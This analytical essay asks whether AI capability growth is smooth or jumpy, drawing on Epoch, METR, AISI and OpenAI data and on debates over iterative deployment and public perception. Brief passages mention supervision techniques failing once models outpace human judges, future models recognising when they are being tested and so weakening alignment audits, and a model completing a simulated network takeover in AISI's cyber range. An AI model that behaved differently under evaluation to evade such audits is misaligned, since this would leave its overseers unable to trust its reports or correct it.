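MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives one author's view rather than the whole institute's, objects to OpenAI's use of the word "continuous". In AI forecasting, the word usually means that progress follows the trend extrapolated from past data. Such progress is predictable, but predicting a dangerous situation does not make it less dangerous. The author considers whether OpenAI might mean "slow and gradual" instead, but rejects this reading. OpenAI also wrote that the world after AGI will probably differ from today's more than today's does from the 1500s, and that it expects the transformation to start within a few years.

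The author reads this as centuries of change in a few years, but OpenAI gave only a rough date for the start of the transformation and none for the end. The objection's logic is still correct, because on Christiano's definition or Davidson's estimate, progress could be continuous and still be too fast for most legislatures to keep up with.

OpenAI can reply that predictability is valuable because it lets people prepare, and that nobody can prepare for an AGI that arrives without warning. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two outsiders' best attempt to explain Altman's reasoning, adds that time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it. This is plausible for safety researchers, who would then have powerful systems to study.

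It is less clear that the same holds for governments. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to go well overall but is not safer in every way, because AI would cause massive economic and probably social change before it could threaten human survival. Officials would have had plenty of warning by then, but they might also be busy dealing with mass unemployment.

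### Lessons that stop working

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) agreed that releasing models step by step was helpful at the time, given proper precautions. But he expected later "phase changes" between models, after which the old precautions would either stop working or no longer match the new threats. He thought several OpenAI releases had already felt discontinuous, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. He gave no measurements, so this is mostly evidence of how the releases seemed to a close observer.

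His argument about the future does not depend on those examples. Greater capability can itself cause a safety method to fail, so the method fails just when failure is most dangerous. The MIRI author quotes an earlier announcement in which OpenAI described such a case. OpenAI said that people will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than they are, so its techniques at the time would not scale to superintelligence. Those techniques relied on people judging a model's answers. They could work well for every model until the judges can no longer tell good answers from bad ones, and then fail, even if capability rises smoothly.

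The same thing could happen to habits the public learns. A lawyer who uses a chatbot that invents court cases soon learns to look up every citation, which protects her as long as she can find the mistakes. The habit will not help much with a model whose citations are all real but whose argument has a flaw too subtle for her to notice. By then, years of successful checking may have made her too trusting.

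OpenAI accepts part of this. It wrote that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future systems and new training methods, and that it tests models during training as well as after release. It also said that the risks of a future model might be unacceptable even given the benefits. In that case, it might restrict the model to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

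That answers a critic who thinks OpenAI would release anything, but not fully Mowshowitz, who thinks iterative deployment is a good policy only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. The document describes what OpenAI might do once it has recognized an unacceptable risk. It gives little explanation of how experience with safer models would help OpenAI recognize one, beyond referring to the company's separate Preparedness Framework. Mowshowitz also warned that anyone who waits to see serious effects before responding to exponential growth will respond too late.

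### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI used GPT-2 as its example of the old view that AGI would arrive suddenly. But Miles Brundage, who was closely involved in discussions about the GPT-2 release, called it "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. In posts that Nolan quotes, Brundage wrote that OpenAI had shared lessons at each step and that "none of it" rested on that view.

The record from 2019 mostly supports him on the motive. OpenAI's stated fears were about misuse such as fake news and phishing, which someone could worry about without any view on how AGI would arrive. "100% consistent" is a little strong, since this was a staged release of a model OpenAI had already trained. But both policies involve taking a limited step, watching what happens and then deciding on the next one. Mowshowitz defends the caution on similar grounds. The full model turned out to be fairly harmless, but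 nobody knew that in advance, and OpenAI found out while it could still hold the model back.

OpenAI's best reply is that it was partly practicing for more powerful models. In 2019 it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release, which fits its later description of treating a weak system with extra caution in order to learn. OpenAI has also softened that description. Mowshowitz quotes a version in which the old view led to caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power, while OpenAI now writes that "safety lessons come from" such caution and that it "initially" did not release GPT-2. But a company can want to practice for more powerful models without believing they will arrive suddenly, so this reply does not answer Brundage's main point.

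Brundage cared about the history because it affects how to judge later releases. If OpenAI was cautious only because it held a mistaken theory of progress, then giving up the theory is a reason to be less cautious. But if caution was sensible because nobody knew what the model would do, it would be just as sensible for a new model today, however smooth the trend. Brundage feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which people with concerns would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and the company would otherwise "just keep shipping". OpenAI can answer this directly, since the same document says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize. By that reasoning, though, continuous progress cannot by itself be a reason to release the next model.

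## Whether measured capabilities have grown smoothly

Test scores are one way to check OpenAI's belief that AI advances continuously, at least for models that outsiders could use. Since 2023, scores have risen steadily on some measures and jumped on others, sometimes for the same model in the same week.

### An index built from many tests

The steadiest record comes from the research group Epoch AI. A single benchmark (a standard set of test problems) is useful only for a while, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models released years apart. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses item response theory, a method best known from exams in which different students answer different questions. Every model has an ability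 C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the results it has, so a model does not need to take every test. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

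On this scale, the record score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI recalculates the scores as new results come in, so they can differ slightly between editions. The scores below, except Astra's, come from a single edition.

| Record-holder | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
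| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

(The table leaves out several models that held the record in between.)

The pace of improvement has changed once. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 remained the top-scoring model for roughly a year, longer than any model since. Epoch finds that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. It later estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering.

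Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to past data, such as a straight line and a curve that keeps getting steeper, and compared how well each predicted results that weren't used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

A change in the rate of progress makes forecasts wrong even without a sudden jump. A forecast made in April 2024 by extending the old trend of about 8 points a year would have been about 14 points too low two years later, or nearly a year of progress at the new rate.

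### How far models ran ahead of the trend

AI Impacts' formula for a discontinuity (the jump above the trend, divided by the earlier yearly rate) works just as well on these scores as on ships and explosives. Epoch's record stood at about 162 on April 23, 2026, with GPT-5.5 Pro, and at 167 on September 3, with GPT-6 Astra. Over those 133 days, a trend of 15 points a year predicts a gain of about 5.5 points, and the actual gain was about 5:

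(5 − 5.5) ÷ 15 ≈ −0.03 years

By this measure, Astra came about 12 days late. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

The 12-day figure is too imprecise to rely on. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from about 159 to 165, and an error of 3 points corresponds to ten weeks of progress. Astra came about three weeks early if one starts instead from the next record, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set in June. The index can rule out a jump of a year here, but not one of two months.

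The record may have jumped slightly since. The website Globaia, which redraws Epoch's data, puts it at 174. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If the score belongs to that model, the record rose by 7 points in 75 days, when the trend predicted 3, and the model came about three months ahead of the trend. But Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122, well below the usual 126, so its figures may not be comparable with the older ones.

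The clearest jump in Epoch's record came with o1 in December 2024. The last record before reasoning models was 130, set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June of that year. At 6 points a year, the record would have reached 133 by December, but o1 scored 142.7. That put it about 1.6 years ahead of the earlier trend, or a little over one year if the earlier rate was 8 points a year. Both figures are far below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. Part of the jump reached the public three months sooner, because OpenAI had released a smaller version in September that scored 136.6.

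Developers' descriptions are a poor guide to which releases are jumps in capability. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol a "step function better" than GPT-5.5 when it introduced the model in the summer of 2026, and Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, thought this seemed accurate. On Epoch's scale, Sol scored 2.4 points higher than GPT-5.5, which had come out 77 days earlier. That gain was slightly smaller than the trend predicted, and Sol did not set a record.

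### What the average hides

Some of this smoothness comes from how Epoch builds the index. If 50 tests counted equally and a model went from 0% to 80% on one of them, the average would rise by only 1.6 points. Item response theory is more complicated than averaging but has the same effect. Following only the best model from any company smooths the line further, because when one developer has a slow year, another has often made good progress.

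In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke the index down by subject for Epoch. Astra scored 166 overall in that edition. It set a record of 170 on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A mathematician and a programmer who both switched to Astra in September would have had different impressions of how fast AI was improving.

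Whether Astra moved the frontier at all depends partly on which tests go into the average. Epoch's average puts Astra 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) has the two tied at 53 on its own index, 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours.

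These figures grow exponentially, so the trend is expressed as a doubling time. In METR's January 2026 data, the doubling time was 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Several later estimates are close to four months.

Whether Opus 4.6 was early depends on which of those rates is used. It came out 182 days after GPT-5. If the horizon doubled every four months, it should have grown from 214 minutes to about 10 hours in that time, so Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a month early. If it doubled every 89 days, it should have reached nearly 15 hours, so the model was almost a month late. METR also corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, or about a month of growth.

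METR is also running out of hard tasks. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current set, and it reported only "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. A horizon that doubles every four months would have reached about 17 hours by then, so the result fits both a model on trend and one far above it. Time horizons therefore can't show whether capabilities leapt at this point, where the question matters most.

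### Single tests that jumped

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goal of a simple game it has never seen, without instructions. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, all on setups meant to allow fair comparison between companies. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called Astra a "meaningful step change" in a comment that OpenAI included in its announcement.

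OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* instead gives the score as 99.9%. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the model loses its own reasoning after every move in the standard setup, but keeps it in the setup behind the higher score. The same model therefore gained 37 points, more than a third of the scale, because the software around it let it keep its reasoning. A company could produce a jump in scores by adding this kind of memory to an old model, without training anything.

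The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw a different kind of jump on its cyber range, a simulated company network that an AI system tries to take over. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a full attack, which it did in 3 out of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

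The number of steps completed rose by about 40%, which looks like a good but ordinary improvement. In the same experiment, the share of attempts that took over the network rose from zero to nearly a third, which is the measure that would matter to a network's owner.

OpenAI's cyber results for Astra, reported in Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, suggest that such gains do not always come from fewer slips. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If its failures had been random slips, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts. So Sol probably could not do many of the tasks, however often it tried. Astra came out eight weeks later and solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI ran these tests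 on its own model, but if the figures are right, Astra could do most of the tasks that Sol had failed.

### How steady improvement produces a jump

A threshold effect can turn small improvements into large changes in what a model is useful for. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right and has the same chance of success at each step. If it is 90% reliable per step, it finishes the task 12% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times). Raising its reliability by 9 percentage points, to 99% per step, raises its completion rate to 82%.

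The example makes the change look more sudden than it has to be. Going from 90% to 99% means making a tenth as many errors, which may take a while. If the error rate per step starts at 20% and halves every six months, the model's success on the whole task goes from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60% and then 78%. That is a very fast rise over two years, but someone who checked every six months would see it coming from the second or third check, unlike someone who tried the model at the start, found it useless and came back two years later.

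Real tasks also differ from the example because models can notice a mistake and go back, which raises their chances, and because one step may be much harder than the rest. If one step is much harder, the success rate stays near zero until a model can do that step, and then rises abruptly. This would happen with a network attack that needs one rare kind of exploit.

Percentage scores can also make steady progress look sudden. Because they can't go below 0% or above 100%, they usually follow an S-shaped curve, slow at both ends and fast in the middle. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* finds this pattern when researchers let a model make more and more attempts at a problem. The formula behind the ECI uses the same kind of curve. If a model's score on a hard test rises from 0.1% to 1% in a year, the same rate of improvement takes it to about 9% after the second year and about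 50% after the third. On a test with a steeper curve, the rise takes less time, so the jump on ARC-AGI-3 from under 1% to over 60% in about six months is compatible with steady improvement in underlying ability.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar debate before ChatGPT. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters could hardly do three-digit addition, but the 13-billion-parameter version could. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

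In reply, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Like the 20-step task, a test that counts an answer as right only if every digit is right gives no credit for getting closer. When they gave partial credit on arithmetic, the same models improved smoothly. Over 92% of the emergent abilities they looked at in a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. They also produced an apparent jump in image-recognition models by choosing a harsh enough score.

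This was a good argument against the idea that something mysterious happens inside a model at a certain size, but it gives less reassurance that people can prepare for new abilities. People usually care whether a model fully succeeds, because a sum that is nearly right is still wrong and an attack that nearly works does no damage. Partial scores would help forecasters if they knew in advance which one to follow and how high it had to be before the ability became useful. In 2023 researchers mostly found the smooth score after they had seen the jump.

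A commenter in the forum thread *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* made a related complaint about forecasts based on how well a model predicts text. He suspected that the overall curve was smooth because it averaged hundreds or thousands of separate plateaus and breakthroughs. If so, forecasters could extend the curve but could not tell where on it a model would learn a particular skill.

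### OpenAI's measurements of prediction

In November 2026 OpenAI published numbers that bear on this complaint. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the company has long tracked progress by how well its models predict text they were not trained on. It now uses a sample of its own code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot. Pachocki prefers this measure because benchmarks go out of date. Tests that suited GPT-3 were too easy by the time of GPT-4, and modern tests would be pointless for GPT-3.

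The measure is log-perplexity. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next), so lower is better and a perfect predictor would score 0. Assuming natural logarithms, which are standard, one can convert each value back into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave the correct token.

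| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further abilities, not yet known |

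Small steps in the middle column correspond to enormous differences in the last column. Pachocki stressed that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year. After it moved to a model at about 0.76, staff who had worked in mathematics saw, in a single chat thread, one answer after another to questions they had long thought about. Pachocki thought something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027.

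He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. He wrote that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He also expects that models in this range will more often realize when someone is testing them, and that the main current methods of auditing their alignment will work less well. He therefore proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on log-perplexity, and cross them only after specified progress in monitoring models.

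If Pachocki is right, a developer may be able to predict roughly when something important will happen, but not what it will be. This is useful for deciding when to be careful, but much less useful to a hospital or a ministry that needs to know whether to prepare for better fraud, better diagnosis or something nobody has thought of. The second premise of the case for iterative deployment, that each model is a useful guide to the next, would then hold for the general level of ability but not for the particular abilities that people have to adjust to.

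Pachocki's evidence comes from one company, and he listed four weaknesses in the measure:

- Developers train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Log-perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress that comes after the initial training on text, above all from step-by-step reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest achievable value, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Near that floor, progress would appear to slow while each small gain brought a larger leap in intelligence.

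The third weakness is serious. Mowshowitz noted in his commentary on the post that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. On Epoch's index they are 27 points apart. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar log-perplexity but are 21 points apart on the index. Someone who followed only log-perplexity would have missed most of the progress between 2023 and the end of 2025.

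The two measures also differ in the shape of recent progress. Epoch's record since late 2024 is close to a straight line, while OpenAI's curve is nearly flat for years and then shows steep improvement in 2026. AI Impacts' formula would give a huge discontinuity for OpenAI's curve because it divides by the earlier rate of progress, which was close to zero. For example, if log-perplexity had improved by 0.01 in three years and then by 0.1 in one, the jump would be worth almost 30 years of progress at the earlier rate. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only to a smaller extent to AI doing the research.

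According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve has this shape only because of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since the sample of text is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for this. Taylor and McCoy explain in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that differences between tokenizers systematically distort comparisons. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer but harder predictions, so its score per token can get worse even if it understands the text equally well. This could have hidden some progress after GPT-4, but it would not explain the steep part in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

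Better log-perplexity also doesn't guarantee better answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the less accurate of two models can score better, because confident mistakes worsen the score so much. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gets nine right and is 99.99% sure of every answer, including the wrong one. The second gets seven right and is only 60% sure each time. The second has the better (lower) log-perplexity, 0.63 compared with 0.92, despite making three times as many mistakes.

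Mowshowitz raised a more basic doubt about whether lower log-perplexity caused the jump in mathematics at all. Everything about these models was improving at the same time, so almost any measure would have changed along with mathematical ability. OpenAI's numbers are good evidence that models made large, unforeseen gains in 2026, but weaker evidence that log-perplexity is the right measure for predicting further gains.

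### Whether Claude Mythos Preview was on trend

People disagreed about whether Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the existing trend because they had different measures in mind. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected partners because of its cybersecurity capabilities. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims about AI, argued that the model was close to the trend, but AISI found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that it exceeded the trend on AISI's cyber tasks.

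Both can be right, because cybersecurity is a small part of general ability, and a model could be far above the trend in cybersecurity but close to it overall. The public measures of general ability do little to test Marcus's claim. METR could give only a lower bound, and Mythos Preview does not appear among Epoch's record-holders, which go from GPT-5.5 Pro in April to Claude Fable 5 in June. Anthropic has a private version of the ECI with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It looks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time and comparing their slopes. This method is unreliable when the change is recent, because one or two strong models can determine the second line.

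AISI's finding deserves more weight for anyone who has to defend a network, because it comes from a direct test of the relevant skill by a body that did not build the model. However, the test used a simulated network, which is easier to attack than one with people watching it. Evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with the finding. Epoch's Luke Emberson counted the serious software vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations disclosed each month. In June 2026 they disclosed about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview.

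That count depends on how people used AI as well as on what AI could do. Anthropic's partners were searching for flaws, and other organizations may have started looking harder after the April announcement. Some of the rise could also have come from other models. Even so, by June a security team that had planned its staffing around the general trend would have faced several times as many serious flaws as it expected.

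## Why steady progress can look like sudden jumps from outside

In March 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Sam Altman whether there would be more leaps like ChatGPT. Altman said that, to him, "it all feels pretty continuous." Fridman replied that it felt like leaps to someone watching from outside.

Altman treated this as a problem with OpenAI's policy. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he said surprise and AI are a bad combination, and that OpenAI's goal was the opposite of "shock updates to the world". If people still felt leaps, he said, OpenAI was "somehow missing the mark", and maybe it should release models "even more iteratively". He admitted he didn't know what that would mean in practice.

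In his notes on the interview, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that by then OpenAI might as well ship in smaller steps. Altman claimed as a success that the policy had made the world pay attention. Mowshowitz was more doubtful about that, saying the attention had drawbacks as well as benefits.

Altman's remedy assumes that people felt leaps because the steps were too large, which was only partly true. ChatGPT caused the greatest shock of all, although measured ability had hardly improved. GPT-5, released 17 months after the interview, was a large improvement over GPT-4, but many people thought it was a small one.

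### The time between releases

Suppose METR's time horizon doubles every four months, which is close to several recent estimates. Then each release multiplies the time horizon of the best public model by

growth per release = 2^(months between releases ÷ 4)

Suppose a measure of AI capability grows steadily by a factor of 8 a year. If a developer releases one model a year, each release scores 8 times as high as the last. With a release every three months the factor is about 1.7, and with a release every month it is about 1.2. The developer's researchers see much the same steady growth in all three cases, because they work with the versions in between. Altman and Fridman could therefore both have been right about the same models.

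The public ends the year in the same place with yearly or quarterly releases, since four increases of 1.7 times multiply to about 8. More frequent releases matter because they limit how out of date people can be. The day before a yearly release, anyone who judges AI by the best public model is relying on year-old technology, and the next model will handle tasks about eight times as long. With quarterly releases, they are never wrong by more than a factor of about 1.7. This is the best argument for Altman's remedy, and it should appeal to a school or bank that has to plan on its own schedule.

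OpenAI's early numbered models came much further apart than that. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, according to the AI newsletter Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, and Epoch AI puts GPT-4's time horizon at 36 times GPT-3's. Someone who tried GPT-3 in 2020 and no other model until GPT-4 could hardly have found the change gradual. OpenAI had released better models in between, but mostly to software developers.

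### ChatGPT and the public's first look

ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on November 30, 2022, is the clearest example of wider access causing a shock. It was a version of GPT-3.5, a family of models that developers could already build into their own software through OpenAI's API. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made it. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, said its raw ability was not substantially different on standard benchmarks. The team had added some conversations to the training data and adjusted the training a little. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the team, said they hadn't wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance."

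The public reacted to ChatGPT as if it were a sudden jump. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports that more than 30 million people used it in its first two months, according to two people who had seen the numbers, while MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites estimates of 100 million. Even by the lower figure, ChatGPT grew far faster than Instagram, which took nearly a year to reach 10 million users.

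OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular. Before the launch, some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, according to an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023). The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that fall to work on more specialized products, and went back to it only when those failed to catch on inside the company. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

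OpenAI's staff had got used to their own models. Some thought a chatbot built on two-year-old technology might seem boring, according to Khaleej Times. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that staff work on the models so much that they "forget how surprising they can be for the outside world".

This is a problem for iterative deployment, because the people who decide how large each step should be are badly placed to judge how large it will look to the public. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, staff and outside groups tried to break it, and trusted users tried it early. But the team did nothing different from earlier releases, and Agarwal said they had not thought of the model as a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already out in the world. They judged the step to be small because the model could do little that earlier ones couldn't, but it looked large to the tens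 of millions of people who had never used a language model.

The changes in ChatGPT went beyond packaging. Fedus said that the conversational data helped a lot, and Schulman said that ChatGPT was better at working out what people wanted. The benchmarks of the time mostly didn't measure this. An office worker can do much less than a programmer with a model that needs a carefully written prompt, so for the office worker there really was a jump in what AI could do.

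Obsolete argues that following instructions was the crucial ability, and traces it to a 2021 version of GPT-3. If that is right, the ability was on sale for at least a year before most people knew about it. More than two years of API releases had given the public very little warning, and releasing API models twice as often would not have changed that.

### DeepSeek's R1 and the people who weren't following

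People can also overlook public releases. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and triggered what Obsolete describes as a trillion-dollar selloff of technology stocks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought people were "way overreacting". In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he said that many had not been following the technology closely, had taken notice because a Chinese company was involved, and "had missed many of the previous steps".

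The alarm was mainly about cost. According to the popular account, DeepSeek had made for $6 million what had cost American companies billions, an improvement of hundreds of times. Amodei replied that the cost of reaching a given quality had been falling roughly fourfold a year, and that the right comparison was with models trained six months to a year before R1. At that rate, a new model of the same quality should cost between a quarter and a half as much. He accepted that DeepSeek had made some important innovations, but argued that R1 fit the existing trend.

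Amodei was not a neutral observer. DeepSeek was a new competitor, and he was campaigning for the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, an argument that would be weaker if DeepSeek had found a way to do without them. He also conceded that one company in China could now make models at or near the frontier, which until then only three to five companies in the US could do. Investors could reasonably sell shares in American technology companies on that news even if they understood the costs correctly, so the selloff is not a reliable measure of how many people had missed the earlier steps.

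According to Amodei, Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable developer in China for over a year. Some investors apparently had not, even though they had a great deal of money at stake. If investors can overlook a series of public releases, a school board or a hospital can do so even more easily.

This limits what more frequent releases can achieve. How large a jump looks to someone depends on the time between the models they try or read about. A person who looks at AI once a year sees an eightfold jump in the time horizon whether the developer releases one model that year or four. To make progress feel gradual to that person, the developer would have to get them to look more often, which it has much less control over.

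### Names that create milestones

Fridman jokingly suggested that OpenAI call its next models 4.71 and 4.72, but said people tend to like milestones. Altman agreed and said OpenAI liked them too, because it was fun to "declare victory" on one model and start the next.

A round version number affects what people expect and when they pay attention. Many had thought GPT-5 would come out in 2024, about a year after GPT-4. OpenAI instead released GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, as well as o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), published the day GPT-5 finally came out, said that none of these was "apparently worthy" of the name. Few people outside the field could have guessed from the names that o3 was much more capable than GPT-4o.

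Obsolete suggests that OpenAI could have called o3 GPT-5. The model, announced in December 2024, beat the previous best results by more than ten percentage points on some of the hardest tests in mathematics, programming and science. By its general release in April 2025, scores on Epoch's index had risen about 21 of the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If o3 had been called GPT-5, newspapers might have reported a great leap that spring and a routine update in August, even though the models would have been the same.

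### GPT-5, a large gain that disappointed people

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after weeks of publicity. New Scientist reported that the model's "modest gains" suggested AI progress was slowing, the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall, and the New Yorker asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this.

Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which was widely considered enormous. The two gains are similar on METR's time horizon measure, and even closer when divided by the time each step took.

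| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Months between releases | 34 | 29 |
| Growth in 50% time horizon | 36 times | 25 times |
| Doubling time this implies | 6.6 months | 6.2 months |

The second step, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, looks smaller only because OpenAI took five months less to make it. METR's revised figures from January 2026 raise the growth over that step to about 61 times.

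Epoch also compared scores on ordinary benchmarks and found dramatic improvement in both periods. This is weaker evidence, because Epoch looked for tests that people were citing at the time and that the older model had struggled with, and any decent successor would look impressive on those. Tests on which the older model already scored high are a worse choice, because they leave little room for improvement. New Scientist's reporter told Obsolete that he had been thinking partly of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, on which the score went from 44% with GPT-3 to 86% with GPT-4 and then rose only a few points with GPT-5. No model could have repeated the earlier gain of 42 points, because only 14 points were left. On a set of difficult mathematics problems where scores could still rise substantially, GPT-4o scored 9.3% in 2024, and OpenAI reported nearly 97% for the strongest version of GPT-5.

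People who were disappointed by GPT-5 were mostly comparing it with what they could get the week before. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford called the model "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people". He found that it did about as well as Google's and xAI's models on a set of PhD-level science questions, failed to beat xAI's Grok 4 on two tests of abstract reasoning, and improved on advanced mathematics in line with the trend.

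The launch also went badly. OpenAI made GPT-5 the only option in ChatGPT without notice, and the router that chose between quick answers and longer reasoning failed immediately, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. Many users were angry at losing models they had grown attached to. Some of the August complaints were therefore about the product and are weak evidence of how people judged the model's abilities. Altman had also raised expectations by saying the model scared him.

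The "normal people" in Wildeford's title had seen much less of the progress since GPT-4 than he had. Three days after the launch, Altman released figures, reposted by Willison (2025), showing how few of OpenAI's customers had been using reasoning models such as o1 and o3. The share using one on a given day had just risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month. Willison took this to show how few people had ever used ChatGPT's menu to switch away from GPT-4o. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) cites this low use to explain the gap between what OpenAI had expected of the launch and the response it got.

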